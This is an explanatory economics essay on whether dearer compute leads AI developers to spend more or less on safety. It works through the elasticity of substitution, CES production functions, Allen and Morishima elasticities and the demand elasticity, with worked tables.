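# Compute Prices and AI Developers' Spending on Safety: The Role of the Elasticity of Substitution

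## What does it mean to ask whether dearer compute helps safety?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. Their largest purchase is compute, the computing power they use to develop and run those systems, which they buy or rent at a price per unit of use, such as an hour on one specialised chip. They also pay for safety work, which is meant to keep the systems from causing serious harm. When compute becomes more expensive, because chips are scarce or a government taxes them, a developer has to adjust its spending and may spend more or less on safety. Economists typically analyse such problems using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a producer can replace one input with another. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) formalises the question of how compute prices affect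 safety, using a model in which competing developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance.

### What a developer buys

Compute makes up more than half of expenses at Anthropic and at the Chinese developers Minimax and Z.ai, according to *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. It puts Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion was for research and development compute, $2.7 billion for inference compute (running finished models for customers), and $2.9 billion for staff and all other costs. These figures are somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports of the company's own projections. The figures for the Chinese companies come from their share-sale documents and put compute at about 57 percent of expenses for Minimax and 62 percent for Z.ai. Anthropic's spending has since grown,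 reaching $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 alone, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

Little of the research compute goes into the training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and basic research. So if the price of compute rises, a developer can presumably cut a good deal of this other work before it has to give up a model.

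*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) divides compute among three uses: serving customers, capability research (which makes models stronger) and safety research (which makes them less likely to cause harm). All three compete for the same chips. But compute is only part of what safety costs. A safety input is anything a developer buys to make its systems less likely to cause serious harm: staff, testing, monitoring, and the compute these use. Performance is how capable and competitive a developer's system is.

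The line between safety work and performance work is hard to draw. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the company's alignment team develops methods for training the model to be helpful, harmless and honest, and also tests and oversees it. Customers pay for helpfulness, and honesty is a safety property that also helps sell the model. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers publish how they use their compute. In doubtful cases, they count work with any positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, call the boundaries "sufficiently fuzzy" that no classification could track exactly what improves capabilities,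 and they too would rather over-count capabilities work than miss some of it.

Both proposals aim to slow capability progress, and the rule makes sense for that purpose. But it understates how much safety a developer buys, because it excludes safety work that also improves the product. That may well be the safety work a developer has most commercial reason to keep when money is tight. A figure for safety's share of research compute would also leave out safeguard classifiers, which monitor customers' use for misuse. Dean and Larsen list these separately from research, and in their illustrative breakdown the classifiers take 4 percent of compute, as much as all non-capabilities research.

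### Inputs, prices, substitutes and complements

A production function gives the most output a producer can get from any given amounts of its inputs. For a household heating its home, the output is warmth and the inputs are fuel, insulation and a boiler. The marginal product of fuel is the extra warmth from burning one more unit while the other inputs stay the same. It usually shrinks as the household burns more. A household that wants to heat its home cheaply moves money toward whichever input adds the most warmth per dollar, until the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of warmth.

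When fuel becomes more expensive, a household buys more insulation, because insulation keeps the house as warm with less fuel. Fuel and insulation are therefore substitutes. A boiler is of little use without fuel, and a household that plans to burn much less fuel will buy a smaller one, so fuel and boilers are complements. In general, two inputs are substitutes if a rise in the price of one leads the producer to buy more of the other, and complements if it leads the producer to buy less.

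Whether two inputs can be complements depends on what is held constant. Suppose fuel and insulation were the only inputs and the house had to stay at 20 degrees. Using less fuel would then always require more insulation. With only two inputs and a fixed output, complements in the strict sense cannot occur. At the extreme, neither input can replace the other, and the household keeps buying the same amounts of both whatever their prices. Strict complements are possible only if there is a third input or the household lets the house get colder. People also use "complements" more loosely, for inputs that are hard to substitute for each other. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily two inputs replace each other. It is the percentage change in their ratio when their relative price changes by one percent, at constant output.

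A price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. If the price elasticity of fuel is minus one half, a 10 percent price rise cuts fuel use by about 5 percent, but the fuel bill still rises by about 4.5 percent. Much confusion about safety budgets could come from mistaking a fall in the quantity bought for a fall in spending. Elasticities also describe how output responds to an input. In Gan's baseline, capability research has an elasticity of one half with respect to compute, so halving compute slows progress to about 71 percent of its former pace.

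A developer can make up for less compute with more safety work to the extent that buyers will accept a safer system in place of a stronger one. A bank, for example, might pay as much for a modest system that has been thoroughly tested as for a stronger one that occasionally does something alarming. But a stronger system may also need more testing before anyone will accept its release, in which case a developer that cuts back on compute has less need for safety staff too. Jensen and colleagues expect consumers to refuse a driverless car that lacks either high performance or high safety, so neither compute nor safety work would be enough on its own.

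### Output as the developer judges it

Output here means the value of the finished system as the developer judges it. This takes into account revenue, reputation, the developer's own losses if something goes wrong, and whatever else its owners care about. Because safety is an input, output has to cover more than performance. Otherwise, a developer would have no reason to buy safety except where it improved performance.

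A developer deciding how much to spend on safety may leave out harm to others. A disaster could cost the public far more than any company can pay. Jensen and colleagues point out that developers that do not bear the full risk may cut safety to be first. They connect this with the "safety tax", the researcher Paul Christiano's term for the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent system that is not.

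Developers will differ in how much they take into account when judging the value of their output. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and a stated public purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same document as downplaying Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety. The two readings are compatible because the duty to balance these interests doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Whatever the weights, when an economist holds a developer's output constant, its value to the developer stays the same but the risk to everyone else can change.

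### Three measures of "toward safety"

Suppose compute becomes more expensive and someone reports that the developer has moved toward safety. This could mean that the developer buys more safety input, such as staff hours, tests or monitoring. It could mean that the safety share, the fraction of spending that goes to safety input, has risen. Or it could mean that the safety outcome, the probability that no disaster occurs, has improved.

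When a developer's total compute changes, the amount used for safety and safety's share of the total can't both stay the same. In Gan's scenario, where a developer's compute doubles every six months, a constant 5 percent share for safety research amounts to twice as much compute after half a year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives a similar real-world growth rate, with Anthropic's compute spending increasing fourfold per year. At that rate, a company could halve safety's share of its compute spending within a year and still spend twice as much on safety compute.

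The meaning of a share also depends on its denominator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026. That figure is not a share of all its compute or of its spending. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the compute share does not show the whole safety effort. A safety team that relies mostly on staff rather than chips would look small by this measure.

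The outcome is harder still to predict, because it depends on performance as well as on safety input. If stronger systems are more dangerous, a developer that buys less safety input can end up with a safer system because the system is weaker. Conversely, a developer can expand its safety team and end up with a less safe system, if the system's dangers grow faster than the team can address them. According to Jensen's plain-language summary of the 2023 paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, making compute more expensive is likely to improve safety if safety research needs a growing share of compute as capabilities increase.

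Even whether to measure the amount or the share of compute devoted to safety depends partly on theory, because inferring safety from a budget requires an assumption about how compute affects it. In Jensen and colleagues' model, safety rises with the amount of compute devoted to it. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows according to the share of compute that safety research gets, so a developer that doubled its compute without changing that share would learn about safety no faster.

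### Three situations

The direction of the change also depends on what the developer can adjust. A developer with a fixed budget spends that sum and gets whatever it buys. One with a fixed output target spends whatever it takes to reach the target, for example to match a rival's product. A developer that can change its scale chooses the size of the project as well as the mix of inputs.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on this. A developer buys 90 units of compute and 10 units of safety input, both at $1 million a unit. The safety input is all staff. The price of compute then doubles, while the price of safety input stays the same. The example assumes that σ is 0.5, so it is hard to substitute one input for the other, and that increasing both inputs by the same percentage increases output by that percentage.

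| Situation | Compute (units) | Safety input (units) | Spending | Safety share | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price rise | 90 | 10 | $100m | 10% | 100 |
| Fixed output target | 87.4 | 13.7 | $188m | 7.3% | 100 |
| Fixed budget | 46.4 | 7.3 | $100m | 7.3% | 53 |
| Free to change scale, settles at 80 percent of former output | 69.9 | 11.0 | $151m | 7.3% | 80 |

The same developer, with the same technology, buys 37 percent more safety input in one situation and 27 percent less in another. When it is free to change its scale, it buys more safety input than before if its output stays above roughly 73 percent of the former level, and less if output falls below that. The safety share falls from 10 to 7.3 percent in every row. Higher compute prices therefore appear to hurt safety if we look only at shares, but to help if we look only at staff numbers under a fixed target.

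The table does not show the safety outcome, which could be better or worse in the fixed-budget row. Safety input falls by a quarter, but compute falls by half, so the system is presumably weaker. With a fixed target, the developer has more safety staff and slightly less compute, so the outcome should improve, at least if the safety work does not itself run on compute.

Which situation fits a real developer depends on the period considered. A research group with a yearly allocation has something close to a fixed budget until the next allocation. Over several years, a developer whose spending grows fourfold annually looks much closer to free scale. In between, contracts can delay the effect of a rise in the market price, because a company that has agreed prices in advance does not pay more right away. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

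A developer whose contract price for compute has not changed may still respond to a rise in the market price. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which the company divides among research, model development, customers and internal use, and cites its statement that demand has historically exceeded capacity. If so, an hour of compute spent on safety costs Anthropic whatever a customer would have paid for that hour. Something similar holds for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that these labs typically get their compute by allocation from a parent company. A parent that can rent the same chips to outsiders gives up more by keeping them in-house when the market price rises.

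## How is the ease of substituting one input for another measured?

Hicks (1932) introduced the elasticity of substitution in *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of *The Theory of Wages*, to work out whether labour's share of national income rises or falls as a country accumulates capital. His rule was that when the supply of an input grows, its share of income rises if its elasticity of substitution is greater than one. Extra capital earns less per unit because the best uses are taken first. But if capital can easily replace labour, the return per unit falls by a smaller percentage than the quantity rises, so capital's total income rises relative to labour's.

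Hicks applied the rule to British figures. The share of home-produced income going to property fell from about 34 percent in 1880 to about 31 percent in 1913. Capital had probably grown faster than the labour supply, so he concluded that σ must have been somewhat below one over that period, though he called such applications "largely guess-work". The question about safety budgets has the same form, with compute and safety input in place of capital and labour.

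Hicks's own formula, for two inputs a and b that together produce output x, was

σ = (marginal product of a × marginal product of b) / (x × the rise in a's marginal product per extra unit of b)

If one more unit of b makes a much more productive, each input depends on the other and σ is small. The other terms make σ independent of the units of a, b and x. The formula holds for constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output.

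The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson arrived at the concept independently, according to the survey essay *The Elasticity of Substitution*. Most people today use her version, from *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933). Like the definition above, it relates the ratio of inputs to the ratio of their prices (Stern 2008, *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity*). With two inputs and constant returns, Robinson's version and Hicks's give the same number.

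### The slope of the equal-output curve

Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, tied the measure to the shape of a curve. They were writing about a consumer choosing between two goods, but the geometry is the same for a producer. For an AI developer, the curve runs through every combination of compute, K (on the horizontal axis), and safety input, S (on the vertical axis), that gives the same output. Its slope at any point, ignoring the minus sign, is the marginal rate of substitution, m. This is the amount of safety input needed to make up for losing one unit of compute, and it equals the marginal product of compute divided by that of safety input.

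As the developer gives up more and more compute, each further unit takes more safety input to replace, so m rises. The elasticity of substitution measures how far the mix has to move before m rises by one percent:

σ = (percentage change in S/K) / (percentage change in m), moving along the curve

or, for very small changes, σ = d ln(S/K) / d ln m. If the curve is nearly straight, the mix can change a great deal while m hardly moves, and σ is very large. If the curve has a right-angled corner, the mix stays at the corner whatever m is, and σ is zero. Exchanging the names of the two inputs leaves σ unchanged.

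A developer that wants to keep costs down, like the household buying fuel and insulation, shifts its spending until the last dollar on each input adds the same output. If a unit of compute costs r and a unit of safety input costs w, the cheapest mix is the one where m = r/w, so S/K rises by σ percent when r/w rises by one percent. In the earlier example, the developer used 90 units of compute and 10 of safety input, and σ was 0.5. Doubling the price of compute therefore multiplied S/K by the square root of two, which lowered K/S from 9 to about 6.4.

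### The CES function and its special cases

Nothing so far requires σ to be the same at every point on the curve. For practical work, economists wanted a production function with a single σ that they could estimate. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced one in 1961, in "Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency", and Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, describes its impact on economic research as immediate and substantial. A contribution to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* also credits Pitchford with generalising the older Cobb-Douglas function in this way. CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution. For compute and safety input the function is

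Y = A × [α K^ρ + (1 − α) S^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, A sets the overall level of productivity, and α, a number between zero and one, sets how much weight compute carries. Differentiating gives the two marginal products, and dividing one by the other gives

m = [α/(1 − α)] × (S/K)^(1/σ)

The cheapest mix makes this equal to r/w. Solving for the input ratio gives

K/S = [α/(1 − α)]^σ × (r/w)^(−σ)

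and multiplying both sides by r/w gives the ratio of spending on compute to spending on safety input:

rK/wS = [α/(1 − α)]^σ × (r/w)^(1 − σ)

In the exponent 1 − σ, the 1 represents the direct effect of a higher compute price, and the −σ represents the developer's response, using less compute relative to safety input. When σ is below one, the response is too small to offset the higher price, so compute's share of spending rises. When σ is above one, the response more than offsets the higher price, so compute's share falls. This is Hicks's rule stated in terms of prices instead of quantities.

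The table applies these formulas to the same developer. The developer starts with a K/S ratio of 9 and equal unit prices, so it spends nine times as much on compute as on safety input. Then the price of compute doubles.

| σ | K/S after the rise | Spending on compute per $1 on safety input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 9 | $18 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | $12.73 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4.5 | $9 |
| 2 | 2.25 | $4.50 |
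| 10 | 0.009 | $0.02 |

To compare different values of σ from the same starting point, one has to choose a new α each time. It is easier to measure each input relative to its starting amount and use the starting spending shares as weights:

Y = 100 × [0.9 (K/90)^ρ + 0.1 (S/10)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As σ approaches zero, ρ goes to minus infinity and the input in shorter supply dominates the sum. The function becomes 100 times the smaller of K/90 and S/10, which economists call the fixed-proportions or Leontief function. The developer uses nine units of compute with each unit of safety input, and an extra unit of compute without more safety input adds nothing. Because the developer keeps this mix at any price, doubling the price of compute doubles what it spends on compute per dollar of safety input.

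At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the CES formula breaks down, because it involves dividing by zero. The limit still exists. Taking logarithms of the general form gives

ln(Y/A) = ln[α K^ρ + (1 − α) S^ρ] / ρ

As ρ approaches zero, so do the top and the bottom of this fraction. L'Hôpital's rule gives the limit as the ratio of their derivatives with respect to ρ. The derivative of the top tends to α ln K + (1 − α) ln S, and the derivative of the bottom is 1. Hence

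Y = A × K^α × S^(1 − α)

which is the Cobb-Douglas function. Here α is exactly compute's share of spending, whatever the prices. In the example, the developer halves K/S when the price of compute doubles, and goes on spending nine dollars on compute for each dollar on safety input.

As σ grows very large, ρ approaches one and output becomes a weighted sum of the two inputs. The developer then buys only the input that gives more output per dollar. Even at σ = 10, the developer has less than one unit of compute for every hundred units of safety input after the price of compute doubles. No AI developer could work like that, because a system needs some compute to exist. A very large σ is therefore plausible only for small changes in the current mix of inputs, if at all.

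The value of σ also determines whether a developer could do without an input. Stern notes that the equal-output curve meets the axes when σ is above one, so neither input is essential. In the example with σ = 2, the developer could drop its safety input, keep its 90 units of compute, and still have 81 percent of its output. With σ = 0.5, output without any safety input is zero, but with 90 units of compute, no amount of extra safety input could raise output by more than about 11 percent. Anyone who picks a value of σ makes such claims about output as the developer values it, perhaps without noticing.

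### Three or more inputs

Developers buy more than two inputs, so the single number σ is no longer enough to describe substitution between them. When there are only two inputs and output is constant, less of one always means more of the other, as the fuel and insulation example showed. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part II*, observed that a third good can make up for a reduction in both of the others. For example, if engineers who make software more efficient replace both compute and safety staff, a rise in the price of compute can reduce the use of safety staff even though output stays the same. The engineers must then be a substitute for compute, because the other inputs cannot all be its complements when something has to make up for the lost output.

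Hicks and Allen called their measure of this relationship an "elasticity of complementarity" and made it positive for complements. According to Stern, Hicks in 1936 and Allen in *Mathematical Analysis for Economists* (1938) later used the name "partial elasticity of substitution" for the measure, which in its present form is negative for complements. Stern adds that most economists came to believe this was *the* elasticity of substitution because Allen's book described no other for several inputs.

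To define the Allen partial elasticity, let e(i, j) be the percentage change in the use of input i when the price of input j rises by one percent. Output and all other prices stay the same, and the developer readjusts every quantity to minimise its costs. Let s(j) be input j's share of total cost. Then

Allen(i, j) = e(i, j) / s(j)

Most researchers compute the elasticity of substitution from the cost function C, which gives the lowest cost of producing a given output at given input prices. They multiply C by its second derivative with respect to the two inputs' prices, then divide by the product of its first derivatives with respect to each price. This gives the same result as computing the elasticity from input quantities, because the first derivative of C with respect to an input's price is the quantity of that input.

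The Morishima elasticity, which the Japanese economist Michio Morishima proposed in 1967, measures the change in a ratio of inputs. When the price of input i changes, it is

Morishima(i, j) = e(j, i) − e(i, i)

The first term is the response of the other input, and the second is the response of the input whose price has changed. With just two inputs, the Allen and Morishima elasticities both equal σ.

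An invented example with three inputs shows how they differ. The last two columns give the percentage change in the amount of each input, with output held constant.

| Input | Share of cost | Compute price up 1% | Safety staff price up 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 50% | −0.60 | −0.04 |
| Safety staff | 10% | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| Engineers | 40% | +0.80 | +0.30 |

The Allen elasticity between compute and safety staff is −0.20/0.5, or −0.4. It is negative because the developer uses less of both inputs when either becomes more expensive. The measure is symmetric, so calculating it from the price of safety staff gives the same result (−0.04/0.1). The Morishima elasticity depends on which price changes. It is 0.4 for the price of compute, because a 1 percent rise reduces safety staff by 0.2 percent and compute by 0.6 percent, and 0.96 for the price of safety staff.

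This asymmetry comes from the third input, engineers. The same one percent change in the relative price of compute and safety staff can occur because compute becomes more expensive or because safety staff become cheaper. In the first case, compute also becomes more expensive relative to engineers, so the developer shifts from compute to engineers. In the second, safety staff become cheaper relative to engineers, so the developer shifts from engineers to safety staff. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou pointed out in 1934 that the measured ease of substitution depends on which price changes. According to Stern, economists then forgot his paper, and Morishima and others rediscovered the point more than thirty years later.

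### The case against Allen's measure, and for it

Blackorby and Russell (1989), in *Will the Real Elasticity of Substitution Please Stand Up?*, argued that economists had adopted the Allen elasticity without good reason to regard it as the natural extension of Hicks's idea. Taylor and Gupta (1990), in *How Misleading Can Allen Elasticities of Substitution Be?*, quote their three criticisms. With more than two inputs, Allen's measure does not capture the ease of substitution or the curvature of the equal-output surface. It gives no information about relative shares, which was the original purpose of σ. And one cannot read it as a measure of how a ratio of inputs responds to a ratio of prices.

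The invented example supports these criticisms of the Allen elasticity. When the price of safety staff rises by one percent, the developer uses only 0.3 percent more engineers, yet the Allen elasticity between the two is 3 because the formula divides by the small cost share of safety staff. The Allen elasticity of −0.4 between compute and safety staff also can't be used on its own to calculate how relative spending changes. When the price of compute rises by one percent, spending on compute relative to safety staff changes by 1 minus the Morishima elasticity, which here is a rise of 0.6 percent. This has the same form as the exponent 1 − σ in the two-input case.

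The Allen and Morishima measures also differ in real data. Taylor and Gupta estimated both for farming in the southeastern United States from 1951 to 1980, with labour, capital, land, energy and materials as inputs. The Allen elasticity between energy and capital was 3.21, which suggests that farmers could replace one with the other quite easily. The Morishima elasticity was only 1.59 when the price of energy changed and 0.80 when the price of capital changed. A higher energy price would therefore have reduced spending on energy relative to capital, while a higher capital price would have slightly increased spending on capital relative to energy. For two of the ten pairs of inputs, the Allen measure was negative while both Morishima values were positive. Taylor and Gupta did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

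They describe those two pairs as complements by one measure and substitutes by the other. Stern's paper suggests instead that the Morishima elasticity was not designed to sort inputs into substitutes and complements. It is nearly always positive, because the use of an input usually responds more to its own price than to any other. The sign of the Allen elasticity does sort them, which is an argument for keeping it, although Blackorby and Russell noted that e(i, j) has the same sign and is easier to interpret.

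There is a better argument when the question is about safety's share of *all* spending. If the price of compute rises by one percent, total cost rises by compute's cost share, s(K), and the amount of safety staff changes by s(K) times the Allen elasticity. The share of spending that goes to safety staff therefore changes by

s(K) × (Allen elasticity − 1) percent

In the example this is 0.5 × (−1.4), a fall of 0.7 percent. Blackorby and Russell's criticism about shares concerns spending on one input relative to another, for which the Morishima elasticity is the right measure. But Allen's measure applies directly to safety's share of the whole budget. Stern, who compared ten elasticities on a single dataset and found that they varied widely, thinks economists should choose a measure that suits their purpose rather than look for one true elasticity.

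Everything above assumes that output stays constant. *The Morishima Gross Elasticity of Substitution* (Blackorby, Primont and Russell, 2007) examines versions of both measures that let a producer change its output when prices change. It finds that the extended Allen measure has all the failings of the original.

### What a constant elasticity assumes

Using a CES function means assuming that the developer can replace compute as easily after a tenfold price rise as after a one percent rise, and as easily in a small project as in a huge one. Hicks did not expect σ to stay constant. He thought that producers as a whole could substitute in three ways, by making more of the goods that need little of the input that has become more expensive, by adopting known methods that were not profitable before, or by searching for new methods. He argued that without new inventions σ must eventually fall as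 producers use up the more advantageous substitutions, but that active invention can keep it high.

For compute, this suggests that σ might be fairly high early in a price rise, while a developer still has marginal experiments to cancel, and lower once those are gone. Suppose the price of compute rises eightfold, and a developer initially spends $9 on compute for every dollar on safety inputs. If σ is 1.5 throughout, compute spending falls to about $3.20 per dollar spent on safety inputs. If σ is 1.5 for the first doubling and 0.5 for the other two, it rises to about $12.70. A researcher who measured σ correctly during the first doubling, and assumed it would stay the same, would therefore forecast a fall in this ratio when it would actually rise.

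Substitution may become easier over time. Hicks thought that a rise in an input's price spurs inventions that save on that input, and these take time to arrive. A σ measured over a few months therefore probably understates how easily developers can substitute over five years. Some of these inventions would have been profitable even at the old prices, had anyone known of them. Those inventions change the production function itself, so the old function's σ can't predict their effect.

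A CES function with three inputs at a single level also gives every pair of inputs the same elasticity, so none of them can be complements. Researchers can avoid this by nesting, for example by combining compute and safety staff in one CES function and then combining the result with engineers in another. Taylor and Gupta, as well as Stern, instead used a translog cost function, in which each input's share of cost depends on the logarithms of all the prices, so the elasticities vary with prices. But this flexibility requires a lot of data. Taylor and Gupta used thirty years of farm records to estimate 27 parameters.

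## When does a single developer spend more on safety as compute gets dearer?

In the CES model, a developer with a fixed budget spends more on safety when compute becomes more expensive if it has good substitutes for compute (σ above one), and less if it does not (σ below one). This rule fails for a developer that has a fixed output target or can change its scale, because σ determines the mix of inputs but not the total amount the developer buys.

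Consider one developer that buys compute, K, at price r and safety input, S, at price w. All its safety input is staff, so a rise in r does not raise w. The developer can buy any amount of either input at these prices, and it always chooses the cheapest mix. Returns to scale are constant, so the cost of one unit of output, c, is the same at any scale. Compute makes up a share s(K) of total cost, and safety input makes up the rest, s(S). Since w does not change, spending on safety input changes by the same percentage as the amount bought.

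### A fixed output target

Suppose the developer has to reach a certain output, and the price of compute rises by one percent. By the definition of σ, the ratio S/K then rises by σ percent. Output stays the same, so the extra safety input has to make up for the lost compute. At the cheapest mix the last dollar on each input adds the same output, and a one percent change in an input therefore changes output by that input's share of cost. Hence

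s(K) × (% change in K) + s(S) × (% change in S) = 0

The percentage change in K equals the percentage change in S minus σ. Putting this into the equation, and remembering that the two shares add up to one, gives

% change in S = s(K) × σ

Neither s(K) nor σ can be negative, so the developer never buys less safety input when compute gets more expensive. It buys the same amount if σ is zero, and the higher σ is, the more it buys.

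### A fixed budget

Now let the developer have a fixed sum, B, and spend all of it. Its safety spending is B divided by one plus the ratio of compute spending to safety spending. With the CES formula for that ratio,

wS = B / (1 + [α/(1 − α)]^σ × (r/w)^(1 − σ))

If σ is below one, a higher r raises the ratio and safety spending falls. If σ is above one, safety spending rises. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where σ equals one, the exponent is zero, so r drops out and safety spending does not change.

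If a developer spends 90 of a fixed budget of 100 on compute and 10 on safety input, and the price of compute rises by 20 percent, the ratio of compute spending to safety spending changes from 9 to 9 × 1.2^(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Safety spending becomes about 8.5 if σ is 0, 9.2 if σ is 0.5, 10 if σ is 1, and 11.8 if σ is 2.

When σ = 0, the developer buys compute and safety input in fixed bundles of nine units to one. A bundle used to cost 10 and now costs 11.8, so the budget pays for 8.5 bundles instead of ten. The developer can therefore afford fewer safety staff, even though their pay and its own preferences have not changed. With a higher σ, the developer is poorer to almost the same extent, but it also replaces some compute with safety staff. Above σ = 1, this substitution adds more safety staff than the loss of purchasing power removes.

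### A developer that can change its scale

A company that sells its output usually has neither a fixed target nor a fixed budget. When its costs rise, it raises its price and sells less. How much less depends on the demand elasticity, η, the percentage by which demand for its output falls when its price rises by one percent.

When the price of compute rises by one percent, unit cost rises by s(K) percent. If the developer charges a constant markup, meaning that its price is always the same multiple of unit cost, the price rises by s(K) percent too. Customers then buy s(K) × η percent less. Because returns are constant and the best mix does not depend on scale, the developer cuts both inputs by that percentage, on top of whatever substitution it makes. Oreopoulos (2004), in *Labor Economics Notes*, calls this cut the scale effect. Adding it to the result for fixed output gives

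% change in S = s(K) × (σ − η)

So as compute gets more expensive, the developer buys more safety input if σ is above η and less if σ is below η, whether or not σ is above one.

Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, derived this formula for labour and capital, and called it and related formulas "the most important in the theory of labor demand". It is one of the Hicks-Marshall laws of derived demand, which are based on the idea that a producer wants an input only because someone wants the product.

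The two earlier cases are special cases of this one. A developer with a fixed output target behaves as if η were zero, since its output does not fall when its costs rise. A developer with a fixed budget behaves as if η were one, because with a constant markup, spending is a fixed fraction of revenue, and revenue stays the same only if a one percent price rise reduces sales by one percent.

If σ and η are both constant, the formula has an exact version for large price changes. Safety input changes by the factor

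(c after / c before)^(σ − η)

In the example, unit cost rises by a factor of [0.9 × 1.2^(1 − σ) + 0.1]^(1/(1 − σ)), or about 1.18 for any moderate σ. The formula also explains the threshold of 73 percent of former output in the first section's example, where σ was 0.5. The developer would settle at that output if η were also 0.5.

The table shows the amount of safety input after the 20 percent price rise. It was 10 units in every case before.

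| σ | Fixed output (η = 0) | Fixed budget (η = 1) | Adjustable scale (η = 2) | Safety share, any η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 9.2% |
| 1 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 10.0% |
| 1.5 | 12.8 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 10.9% |
| 2 | 13.8 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 11.8% |
| 3 | 16.2 | 13.8 | 11.7 | 13.8% |

With η = 2, total spending falls from 100 to about 85. A developer with σ = 2 would have spent 18 percent more on safety if its budget were fixed, but now it spends exactly as much on safety as it did before the price rise.

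### When the amount and the share move apart

The last column of the table does not depend on η. Total spending changes by s(K) × (1 − η) percent, because unit cost rises by s(K) percent and output falls by η times as much. Subtracting this from the change in safety spending gives the change in the safety share:

% change in safety share = s(K) × (σ − η) − s(K) × (1 − η) = s(K) × (σ − 1)

A smaller scale reduces the share's numerator and denominator by the same proportion, so the effect of dearer compute on the share still changes sign at σ = 1, while its effect on the amount changes sign at σ = η. When σ lies between one and η, the share and the amount move in opposite directions.

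In the row for σ = 1.5, with η = 2, the developer's safety share rises from 10 to 10.9 percent even though it employs 8 percent fewer safety staff. It could truthfully announce that it had never devoted a larger share of its spending to safety. When demand is inelastic, safety input can rise while the safety share falls. If η is 0.5 and σ is 0.75, safety input rises from 10 to 10.4 units and the share falls to 9.6 percent.

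A smaller safety team does not necessarily lead to a worse safety outcome. The developer with σ = 1.5 and η = 2 has 8 percent fewer safety staff but also 30 percent less compute, so its systems are presumably weaker. However, some safety work, such as finding out whether a system deceives its users, must be done once per system regardless of the system's size, and a team with 8 percent fewer people will do that work less well.

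### How large is η likely to be?

*Labor Demand* (Angrist, 2024) points out that a firm that sets its own price never stays where η is below one. If η were below one, raising the price would increase revenue and, because the firm would sell less, reduce its production costs, so it would keep raising the price until η was above one. For a profit-maximising developer with some control over its price, a σ slightly above one is therefore not enough for safety input to rise. The lowest boundary such a developer can approach is one, the boundary under a fixed budget.

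The markup indicates how much higher the boundary might be. A profit-maximising firm charges η/(η − 1) times its unit cost, so a price of double the unit cost implies an η of 2, and a price only 25 percent above unit cost implies an η of 5. In the second case, σ would have to exceed 5 before the developer bought more safety input. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models an economy with AI capital in which firms charge a markup of about 11 percent, which corresponds to an η of 10. That markup is a conventional value for firms in general and not a measurement of AI developers, but it shows that η could well be far from one.

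There are two reasons to expect a lower η in practice. First, the markup reflects how many customers a developer would lose if it alone raised its price. When compute becomes more expensive for everyone, rivals raise their prices too, so fewer customers leave. Second, many developers are not maximising current profit. For a developer that relies on investors' money, η depends on how quickly investors withdraw when progress costs more. Investors who believe they are in a race might hardly withdraw at all, which would put η near zero.

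The other extreme is a developer with no control over its price. Angrist notes that under constant returns nothing determines the size of such a firm. If its costs alone rose, it could not sell anything at a profit. For such firms, the formula describes the whole industry, with η as the demand elasticity for the industry's product. Hamermesh proves the formula for that case.

The boundary also differs from one in Yango's model, which concerns workers and AI capital rather than safety. Firms combine physical capital with a bundle of labour and AI capital. At constant output, more AI capital means less labour. But AI capital raises the marginal product of labour if the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1/α, where α is physical capital's share. Since α is 0.33, the boundary is about 3. The reason is the same as for the developer. If a firm's physical capital and the price of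 its product are given, a one percent increase in the bundle lowers the value of an additional unit by 0.33 percent, so demand for the bundle has an elasticity of 1/0.33. At Yango's baseline value of σ = 2, workers and AI capital are substitutes by the fixed-output test, but a firm would still employ fewer workers if AI capital became more expensive.

### What the other Hicks-Marshall laws add

The formula for the developer's use of compute itself is

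% change in K = −[s(S) × σ + s(K) × η]

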